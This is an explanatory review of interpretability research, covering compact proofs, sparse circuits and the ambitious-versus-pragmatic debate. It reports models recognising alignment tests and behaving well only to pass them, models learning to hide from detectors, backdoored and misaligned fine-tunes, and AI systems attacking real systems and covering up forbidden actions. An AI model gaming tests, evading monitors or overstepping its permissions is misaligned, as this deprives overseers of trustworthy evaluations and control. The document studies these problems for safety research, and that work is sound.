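Compact proofs can also help choose between rival explanations. Two earlier studies had disagreed about how a small network combines permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of items. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both had missed and turned the new explanation into a proof. For permutations of five items, the proof ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. The new one may still be incomplete, since it gave weaker guarantees for the other 55%.

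*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to an MLP that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Earlier studies had described what the MLP computes but not how. The paper interprets the MLP's neurons as performing numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up many thin slices.

In all these studies, researchers had to write the proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct one from a crosscoder, which is a kind of SAE that rebuilds the activations of many layers from a single list of features. The proof follows the error through the model. If a layer can magnify an existing error by a factor of up to K and adds a new error d, then

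error after the layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + d

With K = 3 and d = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and 4.0 after four. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave useful limits for single MLP layers but none for the whole model.

Much of the new error comes from features that interact at the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature acting on a neuron accounts for only about 30% of the total feature strength there. Penalizing interactions during training raised this share to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by about 20%. In one layer, a crosscoder with a milder penalty kept 63% of its performance when only the strongest feature at each neuron remained, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. Training can therefore make explanations easier to verify, but a proof for a whole language model is still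 a long way off.

### Is a neural network too complex to take apart?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability starts at the wrong level by studying individual neurons and circuits. A complex system has properties that its parts do not have separately, so meteorologists study larger patterns instead of following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. The essay recommends studying AI at a higher level too, through representations spread over many neurons.

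The comparison with the weather has limits. Meteorologists can ignore single molecules because the molecules are much alike and the weather depends on their average behaviour. A network's neurons differ from one another, and changing a few of them can change a specific answer. Biologists also study complex systems, and they have explained in detail how particular genes and proteins work. Researchers have to find out for each of a network's behaviours whether it depends on a few parts or on countless weak interactions.

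The essay also gives an informal version of the argument from length. A modern model takes up terabytes, so it is unlikely that anyone could describe its behaviour in a paragraph. If someone could, engineers should be able to build a much smaller model that does the same job. This is a good argument against a paragraph-length explanation, but not against a long, well-indexed one. No complex engineered system has a complete explanation that fits in short-term memory.

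Its strongest point is that a summary keeps the main patterns but drops unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. Higher-level descriptions are shorter, but they have the same problem and do not show which exceptions are missing. For example, a single direction for honesty summarises the activity of many neurons and could miss an unusual kind of lie.

Finally, the essay points out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and infers that individual components reveal little. Models may instead keep working because they contain backup components, as GPT-2 small does for its name mover heads, and a circuit with backups still has a mechanism.

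### Networks trained to have small circuits

If ordinary networks are too complicated to explain, researchers could train simpler ones. For *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

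The team then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they mean-ablated everything outside it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

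Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same abilities. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had not managed to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. Some of the extra computation may be due to hardware and training methods designed for ordinary networks, so the estimate does not prove that readable networks must be less capable.

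Small circuits for 20 hand-picked tasks also fall far short of a complete explanation, because most of what these models do is outside those tasks. And explaining a sparse model does not explain the ordinary model people use. The team has begun to address this by training sparse models linked to an existing ordinary model, so that changes in one carry over to the other, but the results are preliminary.

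### Could people follow an explanation built on unfamiliar concepts?

A true explanation might be short and still use concepts that nobody has. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem using AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separate the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. To find teachable concepts, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions illustrating each concept and kept the concepts that helped it with new positions. They also discarded concepts that already seemed to be present in human games.

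Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions based on the remaining concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions and were tested again on new ones. All four did better on the second test.

This suggests that experts can learn something from a network that people had not already worked out. The evidence is limited. The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on other positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The researchers had also selected concepts that a weaker network could learn, so the study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn.

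The grandmasters learned from examples rather than a written definition, so a concept may be teachable even if nobody can put it into words. But a player can find AlphaZero's move without knowing how the network computes it. The players also had many years of chess experience, and few people have comparable experience of everything a language model deals with. If a model used 10,000 unfamiliar concepts and each took an hour to learn, a reader would need about five working years to learn them before starting on the explanation.

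## Should researchers aim for full understanding?

Even if a complete explanation of a large model exists, finding it could take many years, and companies are releasing powerful models now. Partly for this reason, two of the largest interpretability teams have shifted away from seeking one. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks to working on more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. Its team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work. It now favours research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

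Other researchers want the field to keep aiming for full understanding. The two sides agree about much of the evidence but disagree, mostly about which tasks partial understanding is enough for.

### The ambitious aim

A member of OpenAI's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity in late 2025, argued for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. One of the arguments is an analogy with fixing software. A programmer who prints out a few values at a time learns a little from each experiment and may be misled, while a debugger shows the program's state as it runs and can expose many wrong assumptions at once. Seeing inside the model matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as when a model might be cooperating or only pretending to (known as scheming).

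The other argument for full understanding is that future AI systems will probably look very different from today's. If researchers know why a safety method works, they can tell which changes would break it. Otherwise, they may get no warning before it fails.

The OpenAI researcher also thinks the field can measure its progress without an exact definition of full understanding. Two strict tests are causal scrubbing and replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from their descriptions. In both, the model should perform as well as before. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them over time. This can discourage teams from adopting stricter tests, because better work may produce a result that looks no more impressive than the last one.

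The main evidence of progress comes from weight-sparse transformers. The researcher says that about half a dozen neurons and attention channels in these models can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as the indirect-object task. GPT-2's circuit for that task has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. The comparison isn't quite fair, as the researcher concedes, because the sparse models were built to be simple and GPT-2 was not. One of the researcher's next goals is a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

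In the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that the goal is unattainable because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than any person can hold. A weaker goal is for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, the person must show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which again requires all the detail. A still weaker goal is to find answers that are robust but not certain. The reader used to be more hopeful about this, but thinks that backup heads and heads that work against the right answer make it hard in practice. Research with this goal may also be no different from pragmatic research.

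Another commenter replies that simpler methods are limited. Many of these methods find a warning signal inside the model and then use it to improve the model. If developers train a model until a detector stops raising alarms, they may get a model that behaves well, or one that has learned to hide what the detector looks for. Someone who understands the cause of the problem can fix that instead. A third commenter adds that a model might encrypt its thoughts, but it would have to decode them somewhere to use them, so a complete explanation would include the key.

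This reply depends on ambitious research succeeding in time, which the commenter who made it thinks is plausible with about ten years of effort and a lot of help from AI. The sceptical reader also wants ambitious research to continue, because it may produce new tools and apply to future systems. They object mainly to organising the work around a goal they think is probably impossible.

### The pragmatic turn

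Google DeepMind's team explained its change of direction in a post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team was disappointed by how little progress ambitious research had made, including its own. It sees no sign that the errors of learned dictionaries will go away or that readable networks will become efficient enough for the most capable models. Models have also become more interesting to study, because they now show behaviours that safety researchers used to discuss mainly in theory.

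Their leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In Anthropic's existing tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that represents being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team understood very little of how Sonnet 4.5 works, but they showed that the 0% rate was misleading.

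The 8% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. Subtracting the direction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the test, so the true rate could be higher. The subtraction might also have caused some misbehaviour as a side effect, which Nanda and colleagues call a core difficulty of this kind of experiment. Subtracting random directions of the same length would help measure such side effects.

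Nanda and colleagues draw a general procedure from cases like this. Researchers choose an intermediate goal, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. They choose a "proxy task" that measures progress on today's models, such as suppressing the behaviour in one model that shows it. They try simple methods like prompting and probes before inventing new ones. Researchers can also explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that would confirm what it has learned. The team says it would have progressed faster in 2024 if it had judged sparse autoencoders by such tasks instead of by reconstruction error and sparsity. It later judged them by how well they helped detect harmful intent.

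A proxy task can measure the wrong thing. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives more strategically. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also criticises the view that interpretability tools should be judged by a chosen downstream measure, calling it "quietly broken".

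Nanda and colleagues answer that researchers should keep looking for ways to succeed at the task without making progress toward the goal, and change the task when they find one. They add that a task can test understanding itself. For example, researchers can try to discover a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model, or predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a deceptive action. This is a good answer for behaviours that today's models show or that researchers can train into them. For other problems, the team usually prefers to wait until models are capable enough to study. That leaves less time to solve any problem that first appears in a very powerful model.

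Nanda and colleagues call ambitious research "one bet among several" and do not want it to stop, but they would judge it by its results on practical tasks. If a new method made circuits twice as faithful but did not help auditors find more hidden behaviours, the OpenAI researcher would count it as progress, while Nanda's team would not yet do so.

### What neurons can do for safety

Shone and Dunlap tested how useful a partial account can be. In the second part of their study of neurons, they used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons in open-weight models by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, so nobody had to train a dictionary or label examples.

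The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier is therefore the better choice for a company that already has thousands of labelled examples. Neurons are more attractive for a new kind of harm, when nobody has collected examples yet.

The pair also used neurons' output vectors to steer models. Without any labels, the vectors changed behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did, which is a better result than the one for detection.

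To help auditors, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They studied models with three kinds of planted problem: backdoors, behaviours that only a particular cue triggers; emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general; and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison pointed to the neurons behind the trained behaviour, and they built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had.

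This method needs both the original model and the fine-tuned one. It would probably also miss a problem that arose before fine-tuning, because both models would contain it.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, have also helped auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the autoencoders did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

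Shone and Dunlap's last experiment concerns "unlearning", or training a model to forget hazardous knowledge. They studied public models that other researchers had trained to forget material related to WMDP-cyber, a test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks. A model can score low on this test either because the knowledge is gone or because the model fails to use it. Most of the methods they examined appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where unlearning carried over to new questions, it seemed to work through something like a backdoor. A partial account of the models was enough to conclude that knowledge was hidden, because knowledge found in even one place has not been removed.

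### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

It would be much harder to show that an unlearning method had succeeded. Researchers would have to check every place the model might store the knowledge and every way it might retrieve that knowledge. Likewise, in Bau's example of the bank's model, one well-controlled patching experiment can show that gender affected a decision, but showing that gender never affects a decision requires finding everything in the model that represents it, including indirect signs such as a first name.

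A short calculation shows how much a failed search proves. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a model contains a certain harmful mechanism, and let d be the chance that the search finds the mechanism if it is there. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that the model contains the mechanism after a search that finds nothing is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With p = 10%, this gives the following results:

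| Chance of finding the mechanism if it exists | Chance that it exists after a search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.11% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% |

A search that finds four out of five such mechanisms is very useful to auditors. But when it finds nothing, the model still has about a 1 in 46 chance of containing one. To bring that chance below 1 in 1,000, the search has to find more than 99% of them.

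Nobody knows the detection rate, d, for the mechanisms that matter most, because nobody has a collection of naturally occurring examples to test on. Researchers can estimate d using behaviours planted in models. If d were 58%, the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, a clean result would lower the probability that a mechanism is present from 10% to 4.5%.

If interventions confirm that a mechanism causes harm, that finding remains valid no matter how much of the model is still unexamined.

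Researchers can in principle rule out a mechanism without explaining everything, if they show that the unexplained parts cannot matter. The compact proofs in the previous section did this, but the shortest ones gave weak guarantees even for tiny transformers. In a large model, far more would be left unexplained.

Neel Nanda accepts that interpretability alone will not provide robust guarantees. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model had not worked out, and that he saw no realistic way to understand enough of the "complexities and messiness" to give such guarantees. On this view, a lie detector based on a model's activations cannot be the only safeguard against deception.

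He still sees value in such detectors. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and that developers need a portfolio of methods, each of which adds some confidence. The calculation above supports combining methods as long as they don't all miss the same cases. Suppose two searches each find 80% of harmful mechanisms. If they miss cases independently, both miss only 4%, and two clean results lower the probability from 10% to 0.4%. If they always miss the same cases, the second search adds nothing and the probability stays at 2.2%.

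Interpretability's value as extra evidence depends on whether it fails in different cases from other methods. There is some reason to expect this, because a model can write a false account of its reasoning while its activations still reflect its actual reasoning. Training a model against both its written accounts and its activations could weaken that advantage by teaching it to hide the same things in both.

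Models' written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence of how they solve problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers therefore have more need for tools that read activations, but one way of checking those tools is becoming less reliable.

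### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more optimistic in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He called this an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a model's weaknesses and any tendencies to deceive or seek power.

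He wanted this because developers who can't see how a model works can't reliably predict harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out. His main worry was that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

As of December 2026, Anthropic has not reached the goal. Interpretability has helped its staff find particular problems, such as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 recognizing tests without saying so, but nobody has shown that it finds most problems. Showing this would be hard because there is no full list of a model's problems to compare against. For most models in *AuditBench*, tools that read activations added little to what ordinary conversation revealed. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, about a year remains.

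The team's current work, as Lindsey describes it, is also more modest than a general scan. Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Much of the team's recent effort has gone into investigating the causes after these incidents. The team is also developing ways to monitor a model's activations for misaligned intentions that do not appear in its text.

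It is too early to judge Amodei's prediction for 2030–2035. He based it on the field's trajectory at the time, when his company's team was still working mainly towards full understanding, which is no longer the case. Finding many problems with a scan may not require full understanding, but certifying that there are none requires very high coverage. Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable is one reason for more optimism, because if it is right, researchers might be able to study a network directly without first untangling it.

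### Curiosity and usefulness

David Bau responded to the pragmatic turn in a December 2025 workshop talk, published as *In Defense of Curiosity*. He divides his group's research into three parts. In the adversarial part, researchers look for gaps between what a model outputs and what it represents internally, much as a lie detector would. In the empowerment part, they help people learn from AI so that people can still understand a world full of it. The scientific part is the study of what thinking and meaning are. Bau considers empowerment the most important part and thinks researchers do too little of it, citing the study in which chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. But his talk defends the scientific part, which he thinks matters because AI is changing an old, human-centred idea of thinking.

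Bau makes his case with a story about glass. In 1600, glassmakers in Murano, near Venice, made spectacle lenses that helped people read and work for many more years. In 1609, Galileo used Murano glass to raise the magnification of the newly invented spyglass from about threefold to twentyfold. The Venetian senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, which had no military use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance because it gives scientists a second example of intelligence that they can take apart.

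A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long wondered whether the Earth goes round the Sun and hoped the telescope would help settle it. Bau agreed, added this background to the post, and replied that some questions are more important than others. The story is also limited as evidence because people remember the curiosity that led to discoveries. It can't show how often such work fails, which is what worries Nanda's team.

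With this correction, the two positions are closer than they first appear. Nanda and colleagues say that intermediate goals matter less to someone who only wants to understand networks, though that person should still test their ideas on objective tasks. A falsifiable prediction can serve as the task, and Galileo's ideas about the planets led to many such predictions. But if the aim is to make powerful AI safe, Nanda's team also wants each question to be linked to that aim, while Bau would pursue some questions without such a link.

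Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging all interpretability research by whether its findings lead people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They rate work on how precisely it describes the action to take and how well the evidence shows that the action helps. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" rates low on both, while a tested method for editing a model rates high. In another of their examples, a robotics team estimated which training demonstrations were harmful, removed them, and matched or beat the best earlier results with 33% of the data.

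They think the field lacks agreed standards more than it lacks methods, because journals and conferences accept new methods that nobody has put to use. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough.

But people often can't foresee how a finding will be used. Orgad and colleagues themselves mention a 2021 study that described MLP layers as stores of keys and values. The study recommended no action and would have rated low on both scales, but it inspired later research on editing facts. They reply that exploratory work is essential and that not every study has to be useful at once. They ask researchers to think explicitly about who could use a finding and how. This request is easy to accept, but it is a much weaker demand than judging research by the decisions it makes possible.

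A useful action can also rest on a wrong explanation. Orgad and colleagues argue that practical success is evidence that a finding reflects the model and not a quirk of the method. They list fact editing among the successes, but Hase and colleagues showed that a successful edit does not confirm where a fact is stored. Orgad and colleagues also want methods to beat prompting and fine-tuning, work in varied settings and leave other abilities intact. These are good tests of usefulness, but a method can pass them all without showing that the explanation behind it is true.

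Judging research by the decisions it informs can also favour ambitious aims. Someone who must decide whether a model is safe to release needs to know what it will not do. Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. For the release decision, the most useful research might be whatever comes closest to a full explanation.
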